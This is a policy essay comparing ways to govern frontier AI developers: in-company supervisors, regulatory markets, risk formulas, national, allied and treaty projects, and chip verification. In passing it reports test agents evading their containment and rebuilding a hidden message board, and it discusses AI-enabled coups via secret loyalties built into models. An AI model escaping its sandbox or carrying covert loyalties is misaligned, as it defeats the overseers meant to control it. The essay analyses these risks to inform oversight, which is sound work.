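As methods get cheaper, a company below a spending threshold may eventually build what only the largest companies can build today. A large company could also stay below the threshold by splitting its research among affiliates, unless the law counts them together. More importantly, a threshold determines which companies to regulate, but not how. A legislature could use one to require a published safety plan or to appoint a supervisor who can order work to stop, so it can be combined with the other designs.

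### Watching the whole sector

A supervisor inside one company can miss a danger that is building up across several. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a remedy modelled on the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, when regulators began to watch for risks that many banks shared as well as checking that each bank was sound. The proposed system has two layers and covers models that developers use internally.

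The reporting layer works like an emergency service:

1. A company's staff, an outside researcher or a government tester reports a dangerous capability, a security breach or a sign that a model is escaping control.
2. A government clearing house ranks the report by severity and looks for similar ones from other companies.
3. It passes the report to a standing group of specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models.
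4. The group follows a plan that it wrote beforehand, such as cutting a model's network access. It takes extreme cases to the National Security Council.

The other layer sets safeguards by formula. It estimates how much damage a misaligned model *m* could do as

ECAR(*m*) = *C*(*m*) × *A*(*m*) × *R*(*m*).

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning how many systems and users it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry.

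In Mehta's example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it as a research agent. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25, below the example's threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest controls. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the evaluators use the upper ends of their ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the ECAR to about 6.4 × 10^25, and the strictest controls apply. The method cleverly reverses the usual incentive by giving the company a reason to disclose more.

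Two other measures can tighten the controls further. One is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The other counts hours of expert testing, with less weight for testers who are less independent or have less access:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
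| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The example requires 1,000 hours, so the model has had too little testing even though people have spent 1,680 hours on it. The company would have to stop the agent from writing to its production software, and could not give it more users or tools until after an independent audit. Across the industry, the controls would also tighten when capabilities rise quickly and relax when progress slows.

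Mehta presents the weights and thresholds as illustrations to be calibrated in a pilot, and concedes that they could make estimates built on other estimates look rigorous. Banks report against auditable accounts, but no such accounts exist for an AI model's autonomy. Banks have also gamed their own risk formulas. Regulators responded with standard calculations that limit how far a bank's own model can lower its capital requirement, and Mehta suggests similar standard tables for AI.

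The pilot would be voluntary. Mehta proposes that two parts of the Commerce Department run it, but neither has authority to demand incident reports or enforce the controls.

### The five designs compared

| Design | Who appoints the overseer | Who pays | What the overseer sees | Who can stop what | Who reviews the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor inside each company | Presumably the independent body; the company must not control it | All the companies, through a pooled fund | What an employee sees, plus decision records | The supervisor can halt large training runs, releases, and agents outside a sandbox | The independent body, which also reviews failures to act |
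| Regulatory market | The developer chooses from licensed firms | The developer | What the private regulator's rules require | The regulator can impose penalties and requirements; a power to halt depends on the government | The government, which can revoke the licence |
| Verification under SB 813 | The developer chooses whether to hire an auditor | Usually the developer | What the developer agrees to show | Nobody | A state agency, which can end the auditor's status |
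| Regulation of the whole company | The legislature decides | Left open | Potentially all of the company's conduct | Depends on the statute | Courts and the legislature |
| Two-layer system | The government, for the clearing house | Left open | Standard reports and risk scores, but not model weights or user data | Formulas and prepared plans restrict a model, but without legal force in the pilot | An oversight board, courts and periodic votes to renew the system |

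### What each would have done in May 2026

A supervisor with an employee's access could have seen the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May but understood only in July. The supervisor might have misread it too. But the decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues want would include which incidents staff dismissed as minor, so if an engineer had dismissed the traffic, the supervisor would have seen that decision and who made it.

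The supervisor could then have told a senior manager, the board and the independent body in turn. If the manager and the board had each had one week to act, a concern raised on May 20 would have reached the independent body by June 3, well before the July break-in at Hugging Face.

It is less clear that the supervisor could have acted. The relevant power covers decisions to allow agents to operate outside a sandbox, but OpenAI had not allowed this. The agents got around their limits, so a company's lawyers could argue that no power on the list applied. To close this gap, the contract should also let the supervisor suspend any test whose containment is in doubt. This power should extend to restarting the test, since the agents rebuilt their message board once OpenAI's evaluations resumed.

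Whether a private regulator would have seen the network traffic depends on its licence. A firm licensed to test whether models help with biological weapons would have had no reason to look at it, but one licensed to check containment could have required an automatic feed of OpenAI's logs, much as Hadfield and Clark imagine a regulator sampling a bank's transactions. The firm's software might have flagged the traffic sooner than a person would.

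That firm could have warned OpenAI and, if its licence provided for it, the government. It could have demanded tighter network limits, but the general design doesn't guarantee it the power to halt a test. It would also have had to press a major client about traffic that had apparently harmed nobody. OpenAI's record in May might still have shown no problems in the outcomes the government measures.

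An auditor under SB 813 would have been there only if OpenAI had hired one. Mehta's formula would probably have missed this case, because it gives a sealed model a low value for reach. If a model with the training compute in Mehta's example had an autonomy of 0.85 but a reach of 0.01, its ECAR would be about 2.6 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold for the strictest controls. Mehta sets a small minimum for reach so that a sealed model never counts as harmless, but the minimum would have to be fairly large to catch this case.

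Mehta's reporting layer would have done better if anyone at OpenAI had filed a report. A clearing house that received one in May could have prompted Anthropic to search its own test records about two months earlier than it did.

### Capture, scarce experts, delay and abuse by the state

Capture means that an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. A company can capture a supervisor most obviously with money, but also by widening the exceptions in the contract or hiring the supervisor's staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They propose fixed terms, a waiting period before a supervisor can join the company, and publication of every limit on access. A regulatory market also offers some protection against capture, because a private regulator gains customers if it exposes a rival that cheats. But Hadfield and Clark acknowledge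 that rivals could also collude.

The remedies for regulatory capture make the shortage of experts worse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers making staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from the boards of private regulators, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Suppose that 100 people can judge a frontier training run and that 70 of them have worked for a developer. Under a cap of one third, regulators that hired all 30 of the others could hire only 15 of the 70, which would leave out 55 of the 100 experts.

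A waiting period and a ban on owning shares therefore seem better than a strict cap. One team serving several companies would also use scarce people more efficiently than a separate team for each.

Stop powers will sometimes delay a safe and useful model, which is a fair objection to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a low threshold disrupts safe work, while a high one misses dangers. The delays should be tolerable if the list of powers stays short and most disputes end early. Rosenbacke and colleagues say bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest. Delay is also a problem for reformers. California gave its agency almost sixteen months just to write the criteria for auditors, long enough for Jaffe and Sherburn's measure to double about five times at its recent rate.

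A government that receives every company's reports on dangerous capabilities could use them for spying, demand secret access to models, or punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the last of these is plausible. Mehta treats the risk of such abuse as a central weakness of any design with a government hub, and proposes legal limits on how officials use the data, review by judges, and an expiry date for the system unless the legislature renews it. These protections should be in place from the start, because a harsher government could inherit a reporting system that companies built voluntarily for a friendlier one.

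Private overseers offer some protection against government pressure, since officials would have to work through them. But where the government licenses the overseers, the protection is limited, because an official who can shut one down can also pressure it.

### What a company can do alone, and what needs a contract or a law

A company could adopt many governance measures right away. It could publish who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, and who can overrule them. It could make a named person responsible for every important decision and give every AI agent an owner and an expiry date. It could also publish how long development and review each take, along with its rule for what reviewers must finish before the next step. Competition is a poor excuse for not taking these steps, since they neither reveal how to build a model nor slow the company down, but they also give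 no one outside the company any power.

Giving an outsider the power to stop training or release requires a contract, and so does the pooled fund. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as many treaties do, so that the first to sign doesn't fall behind. But this worsens the problem with competition law, because a contract that binds each company only when its competitors join looks more like a pact among rivals. The companies would probably want official guidance before signing.

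Only a law can bind a developer that refuses to sign or later withdraws. A regulatory market needs a law from the start, because no developer has to buy oversight until the government requires it. Any rule that changes how an audit counts in court also needs a law, as does any duty that applies to every company above a spending threshold. Mehta's reporting system can start voluntarily, but it needs a statute before it can compel a report or enforce a restriction.

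SB 53 offers an option between a contract and a new law, because it already makes a large developer's own safety framework binding. If a company wrote the supervisor's stop powers into that framework, California's attorney general could sue it for ignoring a stop. The company could still remove the clause, and would then have 30 days to tell the public. A short amendment requiring public notice before the change would make the clause much harder to drop during a dispute.

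## Would a state, a group of states or investors worldwide govern it better?

Supervisors, private regulators and auditors would leave frontier developers with their current owners, who lose money whenever work stops. Some writers have proposed changing the owners, or at least the people in charge, by handing the development of AGI to one government, an alliance, a treaty organisation or shareholders around the world.

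### A national project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, the best-known early case for a national project. Bostrom describes this vision as an American "Manhattan project for AI" that races a similar project in China for lasting supremacy. The government would own the project, or at least direct the companies inside it, and taxpayers would fund it. Citizens would have a say only through Congress and the president, who could order the work to stop.

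The original Manhattan Project shows how limited that say can be. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after Roosevelt died.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks a national project as the most secure way to build advanced AI, because a state can vet staff and guard buildings more strictly than a company can. He also ranks it as the most likely to provoke other countries and the easiest to misuse. The president would be competing to build advanced AI while also deciding when to stop. A chief executive has the same conflict of interest but is subject to a government.

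Belfield doubts that the United States would nationalise its AI companies outright. Buying them at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet fierce legal and political opposition. The government's main legal tool, the Defense Production Act, mostly lets it require companies to fill its orders first.

Since then, much of the argument has moved from running the companies to owning part of them. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the companies would pay a one-time tax in stock, which a public fund would hold. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reports that President Trump had signalled interest in a similar idea. OpenAI had suggested a "Public Wealth Fund"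 in April, and the American Action Forum mentions reports that the company might donate shares to start one.

Owning half the stock in Anthropic and OpenAI would not give a government half the control. Anthropic's founders could still outvote a government that owned every Class A share, and the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors. Traders Union's *U.S. AI stake proposal gains cross-party backing as labs approach flotations* describes Sanders's plan as including voting rights on the board, but the law would have to rewrite both companies' charters before those votes could block any decision. The government would also gain a financial reason to want the next model released.

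David Sacks, the former AI czar, called Sanders's proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" and also warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026). Fortune (2026) objected that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that both Sanders's and Trump's ideas could turn AI policy into "a vehicle for state control". The most important objection for other countries comes from Quartz, which suggests that allies may start to distrust American AI companies as Washington distrusts Huawei.

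Some people still want the government to take over completely. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into public agencies, with research run like the national laboratories and closer oversight by Congress. Ackerman (2026) made the case again in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Open public agencies would avoid much of the Manhattan Project's secrecy, but officials would probably bring it back if they came to regard AI as a weapon.

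### A partnership of allies

Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost and received access according to what they paid. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

The partners would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one frontier model under strict security. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster and decide every year or two whether to continue. Private developers could keep working on their own at first. Later, the chipmakers would give the partnership priority for their best chips, or sell them only to the partnership, so companies would have to join or work on smaller models.

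Two other institutions would support the partnership. An International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear plants, would share the benefits of AI, write safety standards and monitor whether countries follow them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that did not meet its standards could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, all in the United States or countries friendly to it. By comparison, the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

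Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on five (legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peace and resistance to misuse), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgments, and several depend on the allies being able to restrain the United States. Yet he expects the United States to make the decisions and only inform or consult the allies. The allies could threaten to leave, but he concedes that those in East Asia, who make most of the chips, rely on American protection against China.

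### An Intelsat or a CERN for AGI

Allies had formal votes in Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite network. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar treat Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper.

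When the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964, they allotted votes by expected use of the network. The United States had 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. For important decisions it needed another 12.5%, which it could not reach without some European votes. On some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but could not block them if all three sided with the United States.

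Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a tentative plan based on this history. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AGI and forbid large training runs outside the project without its approval. China could join later as an ordinary member.

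| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules, members or not | 10% |
| Later members, companies and individuals | 23% |

Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. If the project cost $1 trillion, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders an average of about $19 billion each. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States has alone. Major decisions, including releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), which would give the other eight a good deal of protection. Starting or halting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably decide that by itself.

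The two-thirds rule may also be weaker than it looks, because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the organisation counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The allies' protection would then depend on the requirement that six founders consent, which is in the main proposal but not in the draft treaty attached to it.

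Forethought adds technical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the computing power would sit outside the United States, every founder's leader would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and the project would split the encrypted model weights so that using them would require six founders. If these safeguards worked, they would matter more than the votes, but they would have to withstand a country with the strongest AI in the world to help it get around them.

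The plan would also speed up AI development. The project would train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as companies would have used, to gain a lead large enough to slow down later. A project with a safe lead could pause at the most dangerous moment, which no company in a close race can do. But if the lead turned out to be small, or members refused to use it to pause, the project would only have brought that moment closer.

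CERN, the European physics laboratory, has a more equal structure than Intelsat. Each member state has one vote in its council, and members pay roughly according to their national income. Countries set it up because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them, and frontier AI poses a similar cost problem. But CERN's research has no significant military use. Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with staff from around the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could keep its models safe from spies. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, would also be unlikely to join a body that gave each country one vote.

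### Open global investment

Bostrom's alternative keeps private companies and invites the world to buy their shares. In one version, a single company, "AGI Corp", lists on a stock exchange and sells shares widely, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. Governments, pension funds and charities could buy them. The host government might help the company buy its competitors. In another version, several companies compete, as they do now. Private investors provide most of the money in both versions, and Bostrom does not say which he prefers.

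Either the company or the host government could decide that something should not be built or released, and the government could even shut down the development of more advanced models until they met its standards. Bostrom calls this a kind of dual veto, whereas a national project has only one veto. This governance structure is also the easiest to adopt because the present arrangement already resembles it, and has done so more closely since Anthropic's flotation in November.

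| Design | Owner | Votes | Funding | Who may stop the work | Path to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Through national elections only | Taxpayers | The president | New law, emergency powers or purchase |
| Allied partnership | Allied governments and companies | Probably none for allies | Governments, companies and investors | The US government; allies can only withdraw | A pilot, then larger clusters in steps |
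| Intelsat for AGI | Mainly member states | By share, with 52% for the United States | Members, by share | The United States for ordinary decisions; the founders also have kill switches | A temporary treaty among nine countries |
| CERN for AGI | Member states | One per country, if it copies CERN | Members, by income | The members' council | A full treaty |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | By share, with extra votes for some | Mostly private investors | The company or the host government | Share listings and government pledges, with treaties later |

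### Who would have a say?

Bostrom argues that selling shares to the world would be fairer than an American project, because 95.8% of people are not American. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

To calculate it, line people up from the poorest to the richest and plot the total share held by the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. If *B* is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. Suppose Americans, 4.2% of the world's people, share control of a national project equally and nobody else has any. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and

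1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

Bostrom estimates the Gini coefficient for the world's share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which makes open investment slightly more equal than an American project. Taxes on AI profits would increase that advantage, because governments would spend the money on people who own no shares.

By the same arithmetic, share ownership compares less favourably with an alliance. If a fraction *p* of the world shares something equally and the rest have none, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *p*. Share ownership is about as unequal as a project that 8% to 10% of people control equally. The nine founders in the Intelsat plan have about 9% of the world's population, so equal control among their citizens would give 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range for share ownership. The plan doesn't give those citizens equal control, but as Bostrom acknowledges, an American project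 wouldn't give all Americans equal control either.

Share ownership is also a poor measure of influence. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the holders of those last ten would get 1% of the profits and 85% of the votes (10,000 of 11,800). At Anthropic, seven founders control a majority of the general vote, so the coefficient for control would be almost exactly 1 however widely the public owned the stock.

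Even people who invest in ordinary shares often don't vote, because they invest through funds whose managers vote for them. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares these managers to elected representatives, but people choose a fund for its fees and returns, and few would know how it had voted on a dangerous AI model.

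The power to stop a model matters most here, and the coefficient does not measure it. Under open global investment in the United States, the American government can block a release. As in a national project, 4.2% of the world's people would elect the officials outside the company who have that power. Foreign investors would get a fairer share of the profits and perhaps some influence over the company's decisions, but they could not block a release.

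### If the first project becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to care more about control than profits. It argues that whoever builds AGI first might end up governing the world without having planned to:

1. The builders must decide whom or what the AGI obeys. By default, the project's governing board has the final word.
2. If AGI then improves itself quickly into superintelligence, the project gains an enormous advantage over everyone else in technology, industry and weapons.
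3. Unless other countries act in time, the project decides what happens next. It could hand power back, but nobody could make it.

The second step is the weakest. If a shortage of chips for experiments slowed the improvement, or if competitors were only a few months behind, no project would pull far enough ahead. Forethought accepts this and argues only that nobody can rule the danger out. It considers a private company the least likely to get that far ahead, because the government can watch it and step in. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could still threaten to cut off its supply of chips.

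Forethought nevertheless prefers a project led by governments. Company law was never meant to control political power, and an AGI that obeyed a company might in practice obey its chief executive. Forethought also expects the government to seize a private AGI project sooner or later, and would rather have governments plan for that than improvise. It wants several democracies in charge, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

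That leaves out most of the world. One of Forethought's reasons is a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Opposition to dictatorship is a sensible criterion for choosing who controls superintelligence, but a survey doesn't give nine countries the right to decide for everyone else. The Intelsat plan calls its membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as the best that the United States might accept.

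The arrangement is also meant to be temporary. Nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, so Forethought would have the members promise to renegotiate, perhaps with advice from AI. The draft treaty sets a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. Until then, each country's voting power would stay fixed so that no country could gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

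Intelsat kept a promise of this kind in 1973, when permanent agreements replaced the temporary ones and the American share of votes fell to at most 40%. But the United States had expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought recognises that a country whose lead is growing would be less willing to make this trade. A country leading in AGI might be at its strongest when it was due to share power.

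### Coups with the help of AI

A small group might also use AI to take over an existing state. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to try, even in established democracies. It describes three ways advanced AI would help them: they could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, or keep the best AI capabilities in strategy, cyberattack and weapons design to themselves.

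A president who wants to ignore an election normally needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working. Company leaders also depend on their staff, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 when most employees threatened to quit. An AI workforce would remove the need for this cooperation, in a government or a company. Changing who owns the AI would not remove this danger, and could make it worse if it put AI and the army under the same person.

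Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best models with several parties. They also recommend that governments oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That last recommendation counts against every design with a single project. If the Intelsat plan or AGI Corp became the only source of frontier AI, a secret loyalty in its models would affect every ministry and army that used them, and there would be no equally capable independent model to check them.

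### Protecting companies from governments

Bostrom worries about the opposite danger, that a government will seize a successful developer. Defence contractors have mostly avoided seizure, partly by spreading jobs across politically important districts. An AGI company might make far more money but employ few people, and the public might blame it for taking their jobs. Fear of seizure would keep foreign investors away and give rival countries more reason to build their own AGI.

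Bostrom therefore wants the government to promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. He would back those promises with laws and treaties where possible. He also expects wealthy and powerful people to defend the company because they own part of it. The company could also protect itself by keeping data centres and model weights abroad, or by giving foreign governments keys to its American data centres. For example, nine countries could each send the computers a regular signed message, and the computers would run only while at least four messages arrived. At least six countries would have to stop sending messages to halt them.

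These defences would also weaken a government trying to prevent a disaster. Bostrom wants to make it difficult for the government to seize a company while leaving it able to regulate one. In practice, seizure and regulation overlap. An order to stop training for two years might wipe out most of a developer's value, and investors would call it expropriation. Storing weights abroad to make them harder to steal would also make it harder for the government to switch them off.

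Bostrom designed the scheme of keys to protect investors, but it would also give other countries real power to halt the computers, which their shares would not. A version that let them do so for safety reasons would answer much of the complaint that foreigners have no veto. That veto would also make the United States less likely to agree to it.

### Shareholders and entrenchment

Critics of open global investment object that shareholders want profit, while everyone else bears much of the risk. Bostrom replies that AGI could affect shareholders' lives so deeply that they would care about more than dividends. A public benefit corporation could put its mission ahead of profit, charities could own part of the company, and the government would still set the rules.

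The part about government is convincing, but it applies equally to any private company. The rest of the argument depends on investors using influence that most of them don't have. A pensioner who owns a millionth of AGI Corp through a fund may fear a catastrophe but have no way to vote against the decisions that could cause it. The investors with enough votes to matter also have the most to gain if the model is released. Bostrom adds that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission, but under Delaware law they would first have to own enough stock.

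Another objection is that the arrangement would become permanent. An AGI company might grow into the richest organisation in history and use its money to block any later reform. Bostrom replies that his model is only for the period before full superintelligence. Once superintelligence arrives, people will need to rethink governance anyway and may have AI advisers to help. This is hard to reconcile with his promises to investors. People buy shares because they expect to keep them, and every law or treaty that reassures them makes a later change harder. The Intelsat plan is better in this respect because it has an end date.

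Some critics also resent a plan that would make founders and early investors immensely rich for joining a dangerous race. Bostrom has replied that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily without confiscating them. Higher taxes seem enough to address the concern about wealth, but founders would still keep their voting power.

### What the United States and China would have to verify

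None of these designs stops a rival from building its own AGI. The Soviet Union set up a competitor to Intelsat in 1971, although it stayed small. For AGI the obvious rival is China, so Amodei's plan for slowing down also ends with agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments. Each side would need evidence that the other was keeping its word, and Belfield's proposals suggest what that would involve:

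1. *Finding the chips.* Manufacturers give every advanced chip an identity number and report each sale to a register. To check where a chip is, an inspector's computer sends it a coded question and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 2,000 kilometres further away than it should be would answer at least 20 milliseconds late.
2. *Knowing what the chips are doing.* Data centres report how they use their machines. Random chips also receive coded challenges, and one that answers too slowly may be busy with a secret training run. The inspector learns that the chip is busy, but not what it is calculating.
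3. *Visiting the data centres.* Inspectors check that nobody has tampered with the chips or the reports.
4. *Protecting secrets.* Under the START treaties, which limited nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia used special equipment to inspect each other without revealing too much. AI would need its own version, because a careless inspection could give away the model.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country had 10 million registered chips and had secretly moved 100,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors picked 500 at random from the register, the chance that the sample would include none of the moved chips would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But this method would not detect chips that smugglers had diverted before registration, or that a Chinese factory had made and never declared.

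Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge, visible data centres, and concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if it did not. The Intelsat plan would control training runs above 10^27 operations. This limit is expected to be adjusted as methods improve, but like California's threshold, it could miss dangerous models trained with fewer operations. Counting chips also would not show whether a country could contain the AI agents it was testing, which OpenAI failed to do.

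Inspections are politically difficult because they have to go both ways. Belfield would let China buy advanced chips again if it accepted outside checks, but would keep it out of the allied project because of the risk of espionage. China would then be opening its data centres to reassure a group of rivals that was pulling further ahead. It would presumably ask for inspectors in American laboratories too. Belfield allows for inspections of the allied project and suggests the project could share edited versions of its risk assessments. He also argues that a training run would be harder to hide in a project with many partners, which should make the project's assurances easier to believe.

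An agreement to stop would need the same kind of evidence, but would not require either side to accept the other's lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes banning dangerous AI research and verifying the ban in several ways. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could weaken the agreement. Semafor reports that *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes a temporary pause by the United States and China.

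### Short and long timelines

If AGI arrives within two or three years, open global investment has a large advantage because most of it already exists. The existing part is mainly the investment, and the strong public rules that Bostrom also wants are largely missing. Until a government has written those rules, it would give up bargaining power and get nothing in return by promising not to seize AI companies.

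A government could also start a national project quickly in an emergency, but running a laboratory is much harder than forcing one to withdraw its models, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Officials who took over in a hurry would depend on the laboratory's existing researchers and executives. They would also have little time to set up independent oversight, so the risk of a coup seems greatest in this situation.

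Countries would struggle to negotiate treaties as fast as AI develops. Intelsat was quick, and its founders still took two years to get from an American law to a signed agreement. If Congress passed a similar law in December 2026 and the talks moved equally fast, countries would sign in December 2028 and still have to build their data centres. Forethought has also proposed that the United States pause frontier development for one month when AI crosses certain thresholds, and use the month to draft treaties with other countries. Diplomats could finish in a month only if they arrived with drafts almost ready to sign, which is a good reason to write them now. Belfield's partnership could perhaps complete a pilot in time, but he expects the full set of institutions to take years or decades. A CERN for AGI would probably get no further than its founding treaty in the time available.

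If advanced AI is twenty or more years away, the international designs look much better. Inspectors could practise on less dangerous systems, and allies could learn whether the US government respects their votes before the stakes become extreme. Open global investment looks worse, because shareholders would have two decades to entrench themselves. A national project would pass through five or more presidential terms, and a single president who wanted to abuse it might ruin it.

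The allies' power over chips may not last that long. The Intelsat plan and Belfield's chip agreement both depend on a few friendly countries making machines and chips that nobody else can. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making its own equivalents. If AGI takes twenty years, that advantage may disappear before the inspection system is ready. Both plans would therefore work best if AGI arrived late enough for countries to build the institutions, but before China could do without the allies' chips.
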